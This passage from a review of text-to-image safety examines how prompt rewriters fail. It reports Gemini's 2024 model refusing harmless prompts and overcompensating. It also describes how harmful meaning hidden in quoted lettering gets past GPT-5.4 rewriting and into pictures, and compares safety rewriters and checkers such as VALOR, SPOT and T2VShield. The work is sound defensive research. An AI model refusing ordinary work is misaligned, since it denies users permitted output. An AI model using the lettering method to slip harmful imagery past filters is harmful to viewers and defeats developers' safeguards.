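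They wrote 60 harmless goals for this test. Half concerned one part of the picture, such as a dog, a bright red jacket or exactly three umbrellas. The other half concerned the whole picture, such as a beach at sunset, a watercolor style or a view from above. Each goal had six requests, which combined three phrasings with two scenes, one where the goal was plausible and one where it was less plausible.

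The researchers tried nine open models on 200 requests for lettering and kept the four that drew it most reliably, because results from a generator that can't spell would have been hard to interpret. They then added two commercial systems, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2.

### How often the wording changed the scene

| Model | Share of words drawn correctly | Average score on the questions | Goals that leaked in at least one of six attempts |
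|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-2-dev | 55.6% | 0.644 | 95.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 57.3% | 0.535 | 91.7% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 73.7% | 0.379 | 78.3% |
| LongCat | 74.0% | 0.382 | 71.7% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 92.1% | 0.727 | 98.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 94.3% | 0.669 | 98.3% |

The CLIP measure was also positive for all six models, from 0.052 to 0.078.

The figures in the last column are high partly because each goal was allowed six attempts. For the two commercial systems, 98.3% means 59 of the 60 goals. If each attempt independently worked only half the time, six attempts would still produce at least one success in 98.4% of cases. The column therefore doesn't measure how likely a sign is to spill into a single picture for an ordinary user.

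The average score is a better guide to that, although it is a mean of the judge's scores rather than a share of pictures. It exceeds 0.5 for four of the six models, so leakage was not rare. Best-of-six is still a fair measure for an attacker, who needs only one successful picture. At the price the researchers paid, six pictures from GPT-Image-2 cost about 30 cents.

The judge missed leakage more often than it reported leakage falsely. Two of the researchers rated all 1,440 pictures from the open models. When the judge reported leakage, they agreed 97.4% of the time, but the judge found only 82.1% of the leaks they marked. These ratings didn't cover the commercial systems, and raters from outside the team would have been more convincing. None of the scores for the matched pictures exceeded 0.5, so the scenes by themselves don't explain the results.

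On average across the six models, goals about the presence of an object leaked in 93.3% of cases and goals about lighting and general appearance in 94.4%, while goals that required an exact number of things leaked in 77.8%. The researchers conclude that lettering conveys objects, colors and settings more easily than precise arrangements. They also asked the open models for the goals directly, to check that the models could draw them at all, and 96.9% of those attempts succeeded.

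For exact numbers, however, direct requests succeeded only 80.6% of the time, so part of the difference is that these models count badly. The direct and leakage rates also aren't comparable, because the researchers counted each direct attempt separately but allowed six tries for leakage.

Leakage was stronger when the scene made the goal plausible, but it also occurred in unlikely scenes and with all three phrasings. A developer who tests a generator with one fixed sentence could easily miss the leakage.

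Better spelling doesn't solve the problem. In pictures with strong leakage, the commercial systems drew the key word correctly in 92% of cases, so leakage can't be explained in general by a generator drawing a suitcase when it fails to draw the word "suitcase". The open models' results fit that explanation better. In their pictures with strong leakage, the key word was correct in 24% of cases, misspelled in 43% and missing in 34%.

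This is misreading in the terms used for DALL·E 3, like the negation gap, because the rewriter treats the words as lettering while the generator treats them partly as a description. When the words are harmful, it is also pass-through.

### What GPT-5.4 removed and what it kept

To test rewriting, the researchers gave OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 two kinds of harmful prompts. Some were direct requests, 120 from each of five public collections. Another 120 prompts described an innocent scene, with the harmful meaning only in the words to be drawn inside the picture.

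The researchers checked each prompt before and after rewriting with two models, the safety classifier Llama Guard and the language model Qwen3-8B, which they had instructed to classify prompts. A prompt counted as unsafe if either model flagged it. The four open generators then made pictures from the rewritten prompts. A picture counted as unsafe if either LlavaGuard, a vision-language safety model, or NudeNet, a nudity detector, flagged it.

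| Source of the prompts | Unsafe prompts before rewriting | Unsafe prompts after rewriting | Unsafe pictures after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-56K, implicit | 100% | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| NSFW-56K, explicit | 100% | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Unsafe Lexica-4chan | 100% | 20.8% | 28.8% |
| I2P, sexual | 100% | 36.7% | 39.0% |
| I2P, disturbing, violent or illegal | 100% | 42.5% | 35.4% |
| **Average of the direct requests** | **100%** | **42.7%** | **34.5%** |
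| **Harmful meaning in the lettering** | **98.3%** | **87.5%** | **52.5%** |

According to the text judges, GPT-5.4 made more than half of the direct requests safe, but only 13 of the 118 unsafe lettering prompts. Every generator also produced unsafe pictures more often from the lettering prompts than from the direct requests.

The way the prompts were judged helps explain the difference between them. The judges read the whole prompt and did not distinguish between words inside and outside the quotation marks, so if a rewriter copies a sign's wording faithfully, the judges will still find the unsafe words. The pictures are a more informative test because they show whether the generator acts on those words.

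The researchers adapted GPT-5.4's instructions from the template for FLUX-2-dev's own rewriter. The instructions told the model to preserve the objects, scene, style, actions, mood and details of the request. They did not mention safety, so GPT-5.4's training accounts for whatever it removed. The experiment therefore measures how much protection a rewriter meant to improve quality gives as a side effect. A rewriter explicitly told to remove harmful lettering might do better, but the study did not test one.

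A larger problem with the comparison between the pictures is that an automated search selected the lettering prompts, whereas the direct requests were ordinary samples from existing collections. Without that selection, 37.9% of pictures from lettering prompts were unsafe after rewriting, only 3.4 points above the average for direct requests. Most of the 18-point difference therefore comes from the selection. Attackers can also select their prompts, so 52.5% is a reasonable estimate of the risk from a determined attacker, but it is not good evidence that lettering is inherently much more dangerous than a direct request.

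Rewriting made the pictures from lettering prompts safer. With no rewriter, 74.2% of the pictures from the selected prompts were unsafe, and GPT-5.4 cut that rate by nearly 22 percentage points. For the unselected prompts, the rate fell from 61.7% to 37.9%. The study gives no picture results for the direct requests without rewriting, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 helped more with those.

The table also shows that how safe a prompt looks is a poor predictor of how safe the picture will be. Judged by the prompts alone, GPT-5.4 did best with the Lexica-4chan requests, leaving about a fifth of them unsafe, yet nearly 29% of the resulting pictures were unsafe. It did worst with the explicit NSFW-56K requests, leaving two thirds unsafe, but the generators turned those into unsafe pictures only 37.5% of the time.

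The software that classified the pictures was imperfect. Two people labeled 560 of the pictures, and the software agreed with one of them in 81.6% of cases and with the other in 79.1%. The two people agreed with each other in 78.6%, so the software was about as reliable as a third person would have been. But it classified only 33.0% of these pictures as unsafe, while the two people classified 38.2% and 53.2% as unsafe, so the true rates may well be higher than the published ones. The difference between lettering and direct requests is more reliable than the rates themselves, provided that the software made similar mistakes on both.

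All of these pictures came from open generators, without the filters that a commercial service applies before and after generation. The Fudan paper shows examples of commercial systems failing with harmful lettering but gives no failure rate for them. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 doesn't state whether any of the company's test prompts used lettering.

The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI and Google on August 24, 2026, and had received no substantive reply by September 15. OpenAI has since replaced the version they tested, and the open models have newer versions too. Rewriting is still useful with the newer models, so developers have little reason to give it up to avoid the problem. *Qwen-Image-PE* (2026), a report on a rewriter for the newer Qwen-Image-2.1, found that rewriting raised the generator's overall score on a quality test from 54.36 to 62.17.

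### Telling the rewriter to ignore the sign

One possible fix is to give the rewriter a better instruction, which requires no access to the generator. The researchers tried this with Qwen3-30B, an open language model. With the ordinary instruction, 80.4% of the pictures from the selected lettering prompts were unsafe, more than with no rewriter. This fits their remark that rewriting sometimes amplifies the meaning of the lettering. When they told the model to ignore that meaning, the rate fell to 72.5%.

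They also used a crude word-matching test to see what the instruction had changed. When Qwen3-30B rewrote prompts in the ordinary way, 77.5% of them repeated words from the lettering outside the quotation marks, in the description of the scene. The new instruction reduced this to 47.5%, but the pictures improved by only about 8 points, and the generator could still respond to the words on the sign.

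The same test complicates the main experiment because GPT-5.4 had copied words from the lettering into the description in 67.5% of its rewritten prompts. Some of those words may have been harmless, but some of the unsafe pictures probably came from the description GPT-5.4 wrote rather than from the generator misreading the sign. The 52.5% figure includes both cases, and the study doesn't separate them.

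### Where the leakage arises in FLUX.2, and a partial repair

The researchers could examine FLUX-2-dev's internals because its developer has published the model. According to Hugging Face's *Flux2*, the documentation for running the model, the software takes the output of three of the text encoder's layers. Each token therefore reaches the generator as three blocks of 5,120 numbers.

The researchers set one block at a time to zero. Doing this to the block from the deepest layer lowered the share of correctly drawn words by 19 percentage points, compared with about 8 and 9 points for the other two. It also weakened the match between picture and prompt the most, and the researchers infer that the lettering's meaning is concentrated there. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence about spelling, because the match barely changed whichever block they zeroed.

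As the generator removes noise, it settles the layout of the scene before the fine detail. On 126 requests, the scene's resemblance to the meaning of the lettering peaked at step 20, while the letters kept improving until about step 30. The default is 50 steps. The wording on a sign therefore shapes the scene before the sign is legible, and at that stage the generator is using the same numbers to form both the scene and the letters.

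Maps of the model's attention, which show which parts of the picture each word influences most, also support this explanation. In the examples with leakage, the words on the sign were linked both to the lettering and to the dog that appeared elsewhere in the picture, while in the example without leakage they were linked only to the lettering. These are a few selected pictures, so they illustrate the explanation but don't prove it.

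The researchers' repair, selective semantic masking, is based on this timing. The software finds the tokens for the lettering. During the first 20 steps, while the scene takes shape, it blanks out the most influential of the numbers that represent them. It then restores those numbers so that the generator can draw the letters.

Masking reduced the leak rate on 120 lettering requests from 97.5% to 65.0%. It barely affected spelling in those pictures, but it did some damage on ordinary requests. The share of missing words rose from 1.5% to 5.0% in a set drawn from common design tasks. In a set with several pieces of lettering in each picture, it rose from 6.3% to 13.3%, enough for a designer to notice. The overall match between picture and prompt hardly changed in either set.

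This is useful evidence that a generator can draw words while their meaning has less effect on the picture. But the method is not yet a safeguard, because the intended content still appeared in the scene for 65.0% of requests. The researchers also don't report how much the number of unsafe pictures fell. Only someone who controls the generator can apply the method, and an attacker who knew about it could look for wording that still worked.

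The method may not transfer easily to faster generators either. Hugging Face's documentation gives a default of four steps for one fast version of FLUX.2, which leaves little room to settle the scene before drawing the letters.

Kumar found a similar trade-off in stopping offensive words from appearing in pictures. Existing methods for suppressing harmful pictures failed to stop these words and substantially damaged harmless words. Retraining the text encoder worked better and kept most of the quality.

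A service could have stopped nearly all of the Fudan study's lettering prompts with a simpler defense, an input filter that refused whatever the text judges flagged. Those judges flagged 118 of the 120 prompts (98.3%) before GPT-5.4 rewrote them, because the harmful words were in plain language. The filter would also have refused some legitimate posters, book covers and warning signs, and the study doesn't measure how many.

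## Does the rewriter add harm of its own?

In most of the failures so far, the user's request already contained the harm and the rewriter failed to remove all of it. A stronger claim is that a language model makes a vague request more harmful by elaborating it. If so, adding a rewriter could make a product less safe even for users who ask for nothing objectionable.

Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, tested this idea directly and found no support for it. They were studying why newer image generators produced more unsafe pictures than older ones, not a rewriter as such, and amplification was one of two explanations they considered.

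### Newer and older image generators

Diffusion models, the older type of image generator, turn random noise into a picture, guided by a text encoder. Multimodal language models, the newer type, read the prompt and produce the picture within one system. Leng and colleagues compared two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version, with five multimodal models. The study used no separate rewriter, so any elaboration would have had to happen inside the model.

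Each model generated ten pictures for each of 1,184 prompts chosen to produce unsafe content. Many of the prompts came from the forum 4chan and from Lexica, a website that hosts generated images. Thirty short prompts each put a different unsafe phrase into the same sentence, and the researchers rewrote these by hand into 30 longer, more detailed prompts. They switched off all external safety filters and used OpenAI's moderation tool to judge the pictures. On a sample of 400 pictures, the tool agreed with human labels 89.2% of the time.

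The gap between the two types was especially clear on the 30 long prompts. The unsafe rate was 28.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 20.0% for Turbo, while the multimodal models ranged from 30.0% for TokenFlow to 61.3% for Janus Pro. Leng and colleagues conclude that multimodal models are considerably more likely to produce unsafe pictures.

The results are less clear with a second judge, a classifier that agreed with the human labels 73.5% of the time. The table gives the unsafe rates measured with this classifier and the share of damaged pictures in a separate experiment on 50 prompts from 4chan.

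| Model | Type | Unsafe, short prompts | Unsafe, long prompts | Damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Diffusion | 41.0% | 38.3% | 80.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | Diffusion | 43.0% | 33.7% | 66.0% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | Diffusion | 49.0% | 35.0% | not measured |
| Bagel | Multimodal | 62.0% | 61.3% | 4.5% |
| Janus | Multimodal | 39.0% | 31.3% | 4.5% |
| Janus Pro | Multimodal | 70.0% | 65.7% | 0% |
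| TokenFlow | Multimodal | 39.7% | 39.7% | 0% |
| VILA-U | Multimodal | 60.7% | 44.3% | 0% |

This judge rated Janus safer than all three diffusion models on both sets of prompts. The multimodal models also differ from one another more than the two types differ on average. The second judge is the weaker one, so this doesn't overturn the main result, but it suggests that the type of model may not be the whole explanation.

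The two middle columns also allow a rough check on whether elaboration adds harm. The long prompts are the short ones with more harmful detail, yet the unsafe rate fell from short to long for every model except TokenFlow, where it didn't change. With the main judge and an extra picture filter, it rose for Bagel and fell for the other six models in the main study. So the extra harmful detail didn't generally make unsafe pictures more frequent. It may have made them more extreme, which a judge that only sorts pictures into safe and unsafe can't measure. Also, people rather than a rewriter added the detail, and the prompts were already explicit.

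### Were the older models safer, or just worse at drawing?

Leng and colleagues favor the explanation that diffusion models often failed to interpret a complicated prompt and produced a damaged picture, with black patches, unrecognizable shapes or just the words of the prompt. The judge then counted the picture as safe.

To test this, they took 50 prompts with complicated wording from the 4chan collection and wrote a harmless version of each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures 80.0% of the time from the unsafe prompts and 75.5% of the time from the harmless ones, so the unsafe words were not the main cause. No multimodal model produced damaged pictures more than 5.5% of the time on either set. The moderation tool classified 99.4% of the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts as safe.

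A rough calculation suggests that damaged pictures would explain most of the gap between Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and the multimodal models, but not the gap for Turbo. Across all 500 of the 4chan prompts, with an extra picture filter, 2.7% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were unsafe. If only a fifth of its pictures were intact, that is 13.5% of the intact ones, which is close to the rates for four of the five multimodal models (10.0% to 14.7%). The same correction raises Turbo's rate only from 1.4% to about 4%. The 50 prompts were also harder than average, so the correction is too generous.

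A bigger weakness is that the researchers measured damage on forum prompts, while the gap they emphasize was on the long prompts. They didn't count damaged pictures for the English long prompts. When they translated those prompts into Chinese, both Stable Diffusion models had an unsafe rate of zero because they drew damaged or unrelated pictures. VILA-U's rate was 24.3%.

If this explanation is right, the failure is pass-through, meaning that the user asked for something harmful and the newer model understood the request well enough to draw it. A rewriter could have the same effect on an older generator by turning slang or a foreign language into a plain description. Adding the rewriter would then raise the rate of unsafe images, even though the rewritten text would be no more harmful in meaning than the original request.

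### The amplification test

The other explanation was that the language part of a multimodal model fills in a vague prompt with harmful detail before the image part draws it. Leng and colleagues tested this by asking three of the models, Bagel, Janus and Janus Pro, to each rephrase all 30 long prompts. They scored the rephrased prompts with Perspective API, a Google tool that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. They left out TokenFlow and VILA-U, which can't write text when they are set up to make images.

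| Text | Average toxicity | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original long prompts | 0.368 | |
| Rephrased by Bagel | 0.247 | −33% |
| Rephrased by Janus | 0.210 | −43% |
| Rephrased by Janus Pro | 0.117 | −68% |

All three models made the prompts less toxic. The researchers concluded that their hypothesis had failed and that amplification was "not likely" to be the reason for the higher unsafe rates.

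That conclusion is fair for these prompts, but the test is weak evidence against amplification in general. This is mainly because the hypothesis was about vague prompts, and the test used some of the most explicit and detailed ones in the study, which left little to fill in. A model trained to be polite will probably soften a prompt full of obscenities, but it might still add something harmful to a short, innocent one.

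The averages may also hide a few prompts that became worse when rephrased, even if most improved. A polite refusal from the rewriter would have scored as a very mild prompt.

How a model rephrases text on request may also differ from what it does internally when it draws. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained Janus Pro to refuse requests for pictures of feet, a harmless stand-in for unsafe content. The model refused when the request used the ordinary word, but it refused an unusual expression for feet only 24% of the time, and it could still draw feet. How a model handles a subject in text is therefore a poor guide to what it will draw.

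VILA-U provides some evidence against the hypothesis, though the researchers don't use this evidence. The model was often among the least safe in the study, but it writes no text in picture mode, so a written elaboration of the prompt did not make its pictures unsafe.

### Harm that a text score misses

Janus Pro had the lowest toxicity score in the rephrasing test and the highest unsafe rate for pictures from the long prompts. The pictures came from the original prompts, so these results don't show that its mild wording concealed harmful pictures. Leng and colleagues never made pictures from the rephrased prompts, so nobody knows whether those pictures would have been safer.

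A picture can certainly be much worse than its prompt. Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, gave a formal definition of this. Write $H$ for a score of how harmful something is, $t$ for the user's text, $i$ for the picture and $\tau$ for a margin that the developer chooses. Harm amplification occurs when

$$H(i) > H(t) + \tau$$

The researchers, all at Google, found examples in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has no rewriter. The prompt "Person venting frustration" produced a picture with spattered blood. They mapped which words had influenced which parts of the picture and linked the blood mostly to "frustration".

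This is a broader use of "amplification" than comparing a request with its rewritten text. In a system with a rewriter, the total change has two parts. With $r$ for the rewritten text,

$$H(i) - H(t) = \big[H(r) - H(t)\big] + \big[H(i) - H(r)\big]$$

The first bracket is the rewriter's effect that is visible in the text, and the second is the change from text to picture. If a request scores 0.1, the rewritten text 0.1 and the picture 0.7, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 0.6. The rewriter may still have caused the increase in the second bracket by adding a word that is harmless in text but leads the generator to draw blood. Leng and colleagues measured only the first bracket.

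The formula also assumes that text and pictures can be scored on one scale, which is rarely true of real classifiers. One of Hao and colleagues' methods avoids this problem by comparing each picture with others whose prompts had similar text scores, and flagging it if it is unusually harmful for that group. A simpler method sorts text and pictures into the same five levels of harm and flags any picture at a higher level than its prompt. On 1,125 pairs of prompts and pictures that people had rated, the simpler method found 95.0% of the cases of added sexual content but only 55.4% of the cases of added violence.

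### Rewriters that did add something

Some rewriters have made ordinary prompts slightly more toxic. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SSP*, compared several ways of improving image prompts. Two programs built to make prompts more attractive, MagicPrompt and BeautifulPrompt, raised the average toxicity of the text by 21% and 24%. ChatGPT lowered it by 8% when doing the same job.

These percentages represent small changes, because the original prompts scored only about 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The refusals are more striking. GPT-4 declined to make pictures from 5.8% of the original prompts, 21.3% of MagicPrompt's and 17.9% of BeautifulPrompt's, but only 3.7% of ChatGPT's. It may have refused some of them for reasons other than toxicity, and Cheng and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Still, the original prompts were mostly innocuous, and the result depended on which rewriter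 elaborated them. If a rewriter is trained only to make pictures prettier, that training won't necessarily keep them safe.

Leng and colleagues also found that elaboration can make fake pictures harder to detect, which may be harmful depending on how someone uses them. GPT-4o expanded 1,000 harmless captions in two rounds, using the real photographs that went with them. When multimodal models generated pictures from the expanded captions, a detector's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 79.9% for TokenFlow and from 98.2% to 87.7% for VILA-U. It stayed near 99.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Nothing in the captions was toxic, so a toxicity score could not have measured the change.

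The best-studied additions that rewriters make are assumptions about people. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) examined image generators whose text encoder is a language model with its own system prompt. For requests that named only an occupation, they had the language model turn its internal representation back into words. The words often included a gender that the user hadn't mentioned, but did so much less often when the researchers removed the system prompt. The decoded text and the finished picture agreed on such attributes in 64% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without the rate expected by chance, which could be high if most of the pictures show the same sort of person.

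Removing the system prompt only slightly reduced bias in the pictures. Park and colleagues scored bias from 0, for an even mix of people, to 1. The score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA 1.5.

They also tried adding a fixed instruction to be fair to the prompts that named only an occupation. The bias score rose from 0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 for SANA 1.5. When the model instead wrote new instructions for each request and left the user's specifications unchanged, the scores fell to 0.804 and 0.746. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) had more success rewriting the user's prompt, which made the pictures more varied and less biased. But when the prompt was elaborate, the results sometimes departed from what the user wanted.

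### Google's Gemini images in February 2024

Google had a public failure of this kind without any attacker. In early February 2024, it added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, and within three weeks users were sharing historically false pictures. The Associated Press reported that these included a Black woman as a founding father of the United States and Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Nazi era, but it couldn't verify which prompts had produced them. Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people on February 22, in an announcement reproduced by Fortune (2024).

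Google's fullest explanation came the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* by Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, who gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts. Together, these led the model to overcompensate in some cases and refuse too much in others.

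Raghavan's account of the false pictures does not mention prompt rewriting. "Tuning" could mean further training of the image model, written instructions to a language model, or both. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was no more specific. According to Mobile World Live, he told a conference that Google had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly".

The claim that a rewriter was responsible comes from the press. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* presents it as fact but names no source. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Gemini apparently inserted terms such as "South Asian" into prompts. The report cites an X user who claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe its own instructions. This is weak evidence because chatbots can invent such descriptions.

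Solana gives the most detailed account in *Google's Culture of Fear*, a Pirate Wires article openly hostile to Google's diversity policies. Citing unnamed people close to the project, he describes a small language model that Google trained specifically to rewrite image prompts for diversity. In his example, it turned a request for an auto mechanic into several descriptions of mechanics of different ethnic origins. The account is plausible and resembles what OpenAI publicly documented for DALL·E 3, whose rewriter added people nobody had requested. But Google has not confirmed it.

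Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, told The Washington Post (2024) that Google might have been adding terms to prompts, or might have generated more pictures than it displayed and ranked those of darker-skinned people higher. The second method involves no rewriting. Both suggestions were conjecture, and Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions. It is also unclear how common the problem was. When a Post reporter asked for an engineer, a teacher and a handsome man, among others, Gemini drew white people.

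If the press accounts are right, the requests were harmless and the rewriter added the detail that made the pictures false. Park and colleagues' result with a fixed fairness instruction is similar in that a general rule about people did badly when applied without regard to the particular request.

The incident also shows why a toxicity score is the wrong measure for some additions. A prompt for an Asian man in a uniform is not toxic, and a filter for violence or nudity would pass the picture. The picture is offensive only as an answer to a request for a German soldier of 1943, so a judge needs to see the original request as well.

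### Evidence that would show a rewriter is the source

The Fudan study of words drawn inside pictures comes closest to direct evidence. The pictures were unsafe more often with Qwen3-30B as the rewriter than with no rewriter, but the harmful words were already in those requests.

A study would have to start with harmless requests to show that a rewriter adds harm. The requests should be in plain language, because a rewriter that decodes a hidden meaning will seem to have added it. The basic test is to run the same generator on each request with and without the rewriter, then judge the pictures. This is practical even for a model that elaborates requests internally. *Thinking in Pictures* (2026) reports that Bagel's quality score rose from 33.6 to 39.7 out of 100 when it wrote out its reasoning before drawing, and the same experiment could count unsafe pictures instead.

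A higher unsafe rate with the rewriter would not be enough to show that the rewriter adds harm of its own. The rewriter might only have helped the generator draw something it would otherwise have garbled, which is the explanation Leng and colleagues give. Researchers could check this by counting damaged pictures with and without the rewriter. They could also delete the rewriter's specific addition, keep the rest of its text, and generate the picture again. If the harm reliably disappears over repeated runs, the addition caused it.

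Google's records might show whether the rewriter caused Gemini's error. If the text that reached the image model specified an ethnic origin the user hadn't mentioned, and the picture followed it, the rewriter introduced the error. If the text was unchanged, the cause was elsewhere, such as the image model's training or the choice of which pictures to display.

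## Image rewriters built for safety and the checks placed after them

A rewriter meant to improve pictures can remove some harm as a side effect, as GPT-5.4 did with the prompts in the Fudan study. Researchers have also built rewriters mainly for safety. They expect rewriting to fail sometimes, so they add a check on the new text, the finished picture, or both. The protection depends on what the check examines and what the system does when the text or picture fails.

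### What each system checks, and when

*Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* describes VALOR, a system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that rewrites a request only if a detector flags it. VALOR checks for blocklisted words and measures how close the request's meaning is to a list of unsafe phrases. It also looks for combinations of a place and an act that might be acceptable separately, such as pole dancing in Congress. Another module parses the grammar to find words such as "forbidden" applied to something unsafe.

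The rewriter's instructions depend on the type of risk. For ordinary unsafe content, they list words to avoid and advise expressing prohibitions through abstract symbols, which is sensible because image generators have trouble with negation.

VALOR replaces the user's prompt with the new one only if the new one passes another safety check, and the developers don't say what happens if it fails. Taken literally, their rule would keep the user's original request, which would be worse than refusing. A checker then examines the generated picture. If the picture is unsafe, VALOR adds a phrase asking for a respectful illustration style and generates a second picture, which the method as described doesn't check.

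*Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, from Korea University, describes a system that first generates an image from the user's original prompt. A vision-language model then either keeps the image or rewrites the prompt, for up to three rounds in the main experiments. The system can leave an alarming prompt unchanged if the image it produces is harmless. If the model rejects every image it checks, the user receives the final image unchecked.

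After three rounds, a refiner with 3 billion parameters had kept a picture in only 14.8% of cases, so about 85% of the final pictures had not been examined. A refiner with 7 billion parameters kept a picture in 89.0% of cases. The larger refiner's unsafe rate was slightly higher, at 16% compared with 13%, but its pictures matched the requests better.

*T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies rewriting to video generation. A language model that can also process images first explains what the request means and what the user may intend. It then lists the risky elements with a remedy for each, rewrites the request, and checks the rewrite. To help the model, the software retrieves similar cases from a collection of 143 harmless and 717 harmful videos with descriptions.

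Harm in a video may last only a few frames, so T2VShield checks the finished video as a whole, in clips of about 15 frames, and in clips of about 5. One classifier checks individual frames, and another checks a written description of the clip. If either flags any clip, the whole video counts as unsafe. Checking so many clips makes a brief violent scene harder to miss, but it also makes false alarms on harmless videos more likely.

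### SPOT and the nearest safe prompt

In *SPOT*, Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026) aim to rewrite a request as the safe prompt closest to the user's own. They call this projection, a term from geometry for moving a point to the nearest point of a region. This aim rules out a rewriter that makes every request safe by ignoring it and asking for something harmless, such as a picture of a meadow.

Write $c$ for the user's prompt. One prompt can lead to many pictures, and $G^*(\cdot \mid c)$ stands for the probabilities of those pictures when nobody has modified the generator. A function $U$ gives each picture $x$ an unsafety score from 0 to 1. The risk of a prompt is the average score of its pictures:

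$$u(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G^*(\cdot \mid c)}\,[U(x)]$$

The developer chooses a limit, $\tau$. The safe set contains every prompt whose risk is within it:

$$C_\tau = \{c : u(c) \le \tau\}$$

A sentence encoder turns each prompt into a vector, and the distance $d(c, c')$ between two prompts is the angle between their vectors. The ideal rewrite $c^*$ is the member of the safe set at the smallest distance from the request:

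$$c^* = \arg\min_{c' \in C_\tau} d(c, c')$$

If the request is already safe, its distance from itself is zero and it stays as it is.

An exact projection would guarantee that the new prompt's average risk was at most $\tau$, and that no safe prompt was closer to the request. But computing it would mean knowing the average risk of every possible prompt, and estimating even one takes many pictures. SPOT therefore has a language model propose 16 rewrites and estimate the risk of each from its text. The software chooses the prompt with the lowest value of

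$$J = d(c, c') + \alpha \max\big(0,\ \hat{u}(c') - \tau\big)$$

$\hat{u}$ is the language model's estimate of a prompt's risk, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for exceeding the limit $\tau$. By default $\tau$ is 0.05 and $\alpha$ is 20. Suppose one rewrite has a distance of 0.3 and an estimated risk of 0.06, for a total of 0.3 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.5. Another has a distance of 0.8 and an estimated risk of 0.04, for a total of 0.8. SPOT ranks the first higher because its total is lower, although its estimated risk is over the limit. The search can continue from there for up to three steps, stopping early once the estimate is within the limit.

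SPOT then generates a picture, and a vision-language model trained for safety scores it against the same limit. If the picture fails, SPOT starts again from the user's request. SPOT took 1.78 attempts on average. For 3.6% of prompts, every allowed attempt failed and SPOT returned the last picture, although refusing would have been safer.

The approximation loses both guarantees. The language model may not have proposed the closest safe prompt, and Lee and colleagues say the result is "not a certified metric projection". Approving one picture also doesn't establish that the prompt's average risk is low. If a prompt led to an unsafe picture one time in four, even a perfect checker would approve the prompt three times in four. This doesn't harm a user who receives only the approved picture, but a service that reused the prompt would have to check every new picture.

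SPOT only approximates a true projection. Applying a true projection a second time changes nothing, because the first result is already in the safe set. When the researchers ran SPOT on its own output, 77.85% of the prompts stayed the same.

### Unsafe rates before and after

The table gives a selection of the developers' own results. The VALOR figures are with DeepSeek 7B, a mid-sized language model, as the rewriter.

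| System | Generator | Test prompts | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALOR | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | I2P, sexual | 32.1% | 7.3% |
| VALOR | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Value-412, conduct in sensitive places | 15.1% | 3.9% |
| VALOR | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Intent-452, ambiguous intentions | 9.5% | 5.1% |
| SPOT | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CoProV2, seven kinds of harm | 51% | 4% |
| Iterative Prompt Refinement | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | I2P, 300 prompts | 49% | 13% |
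| Iterative Prompt Refinement | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Fixed templates with unsafe phrases | 72% | 18% |
| T2VShield | Open-Sora | T2VSafetyBench, 280 prompts | 52.9% | 17.2% |
| T2VShield | Kling, a commercial service | Attack prompts | 75.5% | 9.1% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because their prompts, generators and judges differ. Lee and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running the three image systems on the same tests with Stable Diffusion 1.5. COCO, in the last row, is a collection of ordinary photographs with captions.

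| | No safeguard | VALOR | Iterative Prompt Refinement | SPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe pictures, CoProV2 | 51% | 16% | 8% | 4% |
| Unsafe pictures, I2P | 36% | 18% | 8% | 6% |
| Unsafe pictures, Unsafe Diffusion | 52% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| COCO captions left unchanged | | 92.4% | 54.9% | 97.7% |

SPOT's developers ran this comparison and tuned SPOT on CoProV2, though it also did best on the other two sets. They measured a lower unsafe rate for Iterative Prompt Refinement on I2P than its own developers report, so they don't seem to have put that method at a disadvantage.

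The measured benefit of Iterative Prompt Refinement depends heavily on the judge. Iterative Prompt Refinement trained its refiner with rewards from Q16, a classifier of inappropriate pictures, and then used Q16 as one of the judges. The unsafe rate fell by 73% with Q16 as the judge, but by 56%, from 25% to 11%, with a classifier that had played no part in training. With that second classifier, the unsafe rate after one round was 14%, compared with 13% for POSI, an older rewriter that never sees a picture. By this measure, looking at the picture improved on rewriting the text alone only after further rounds.

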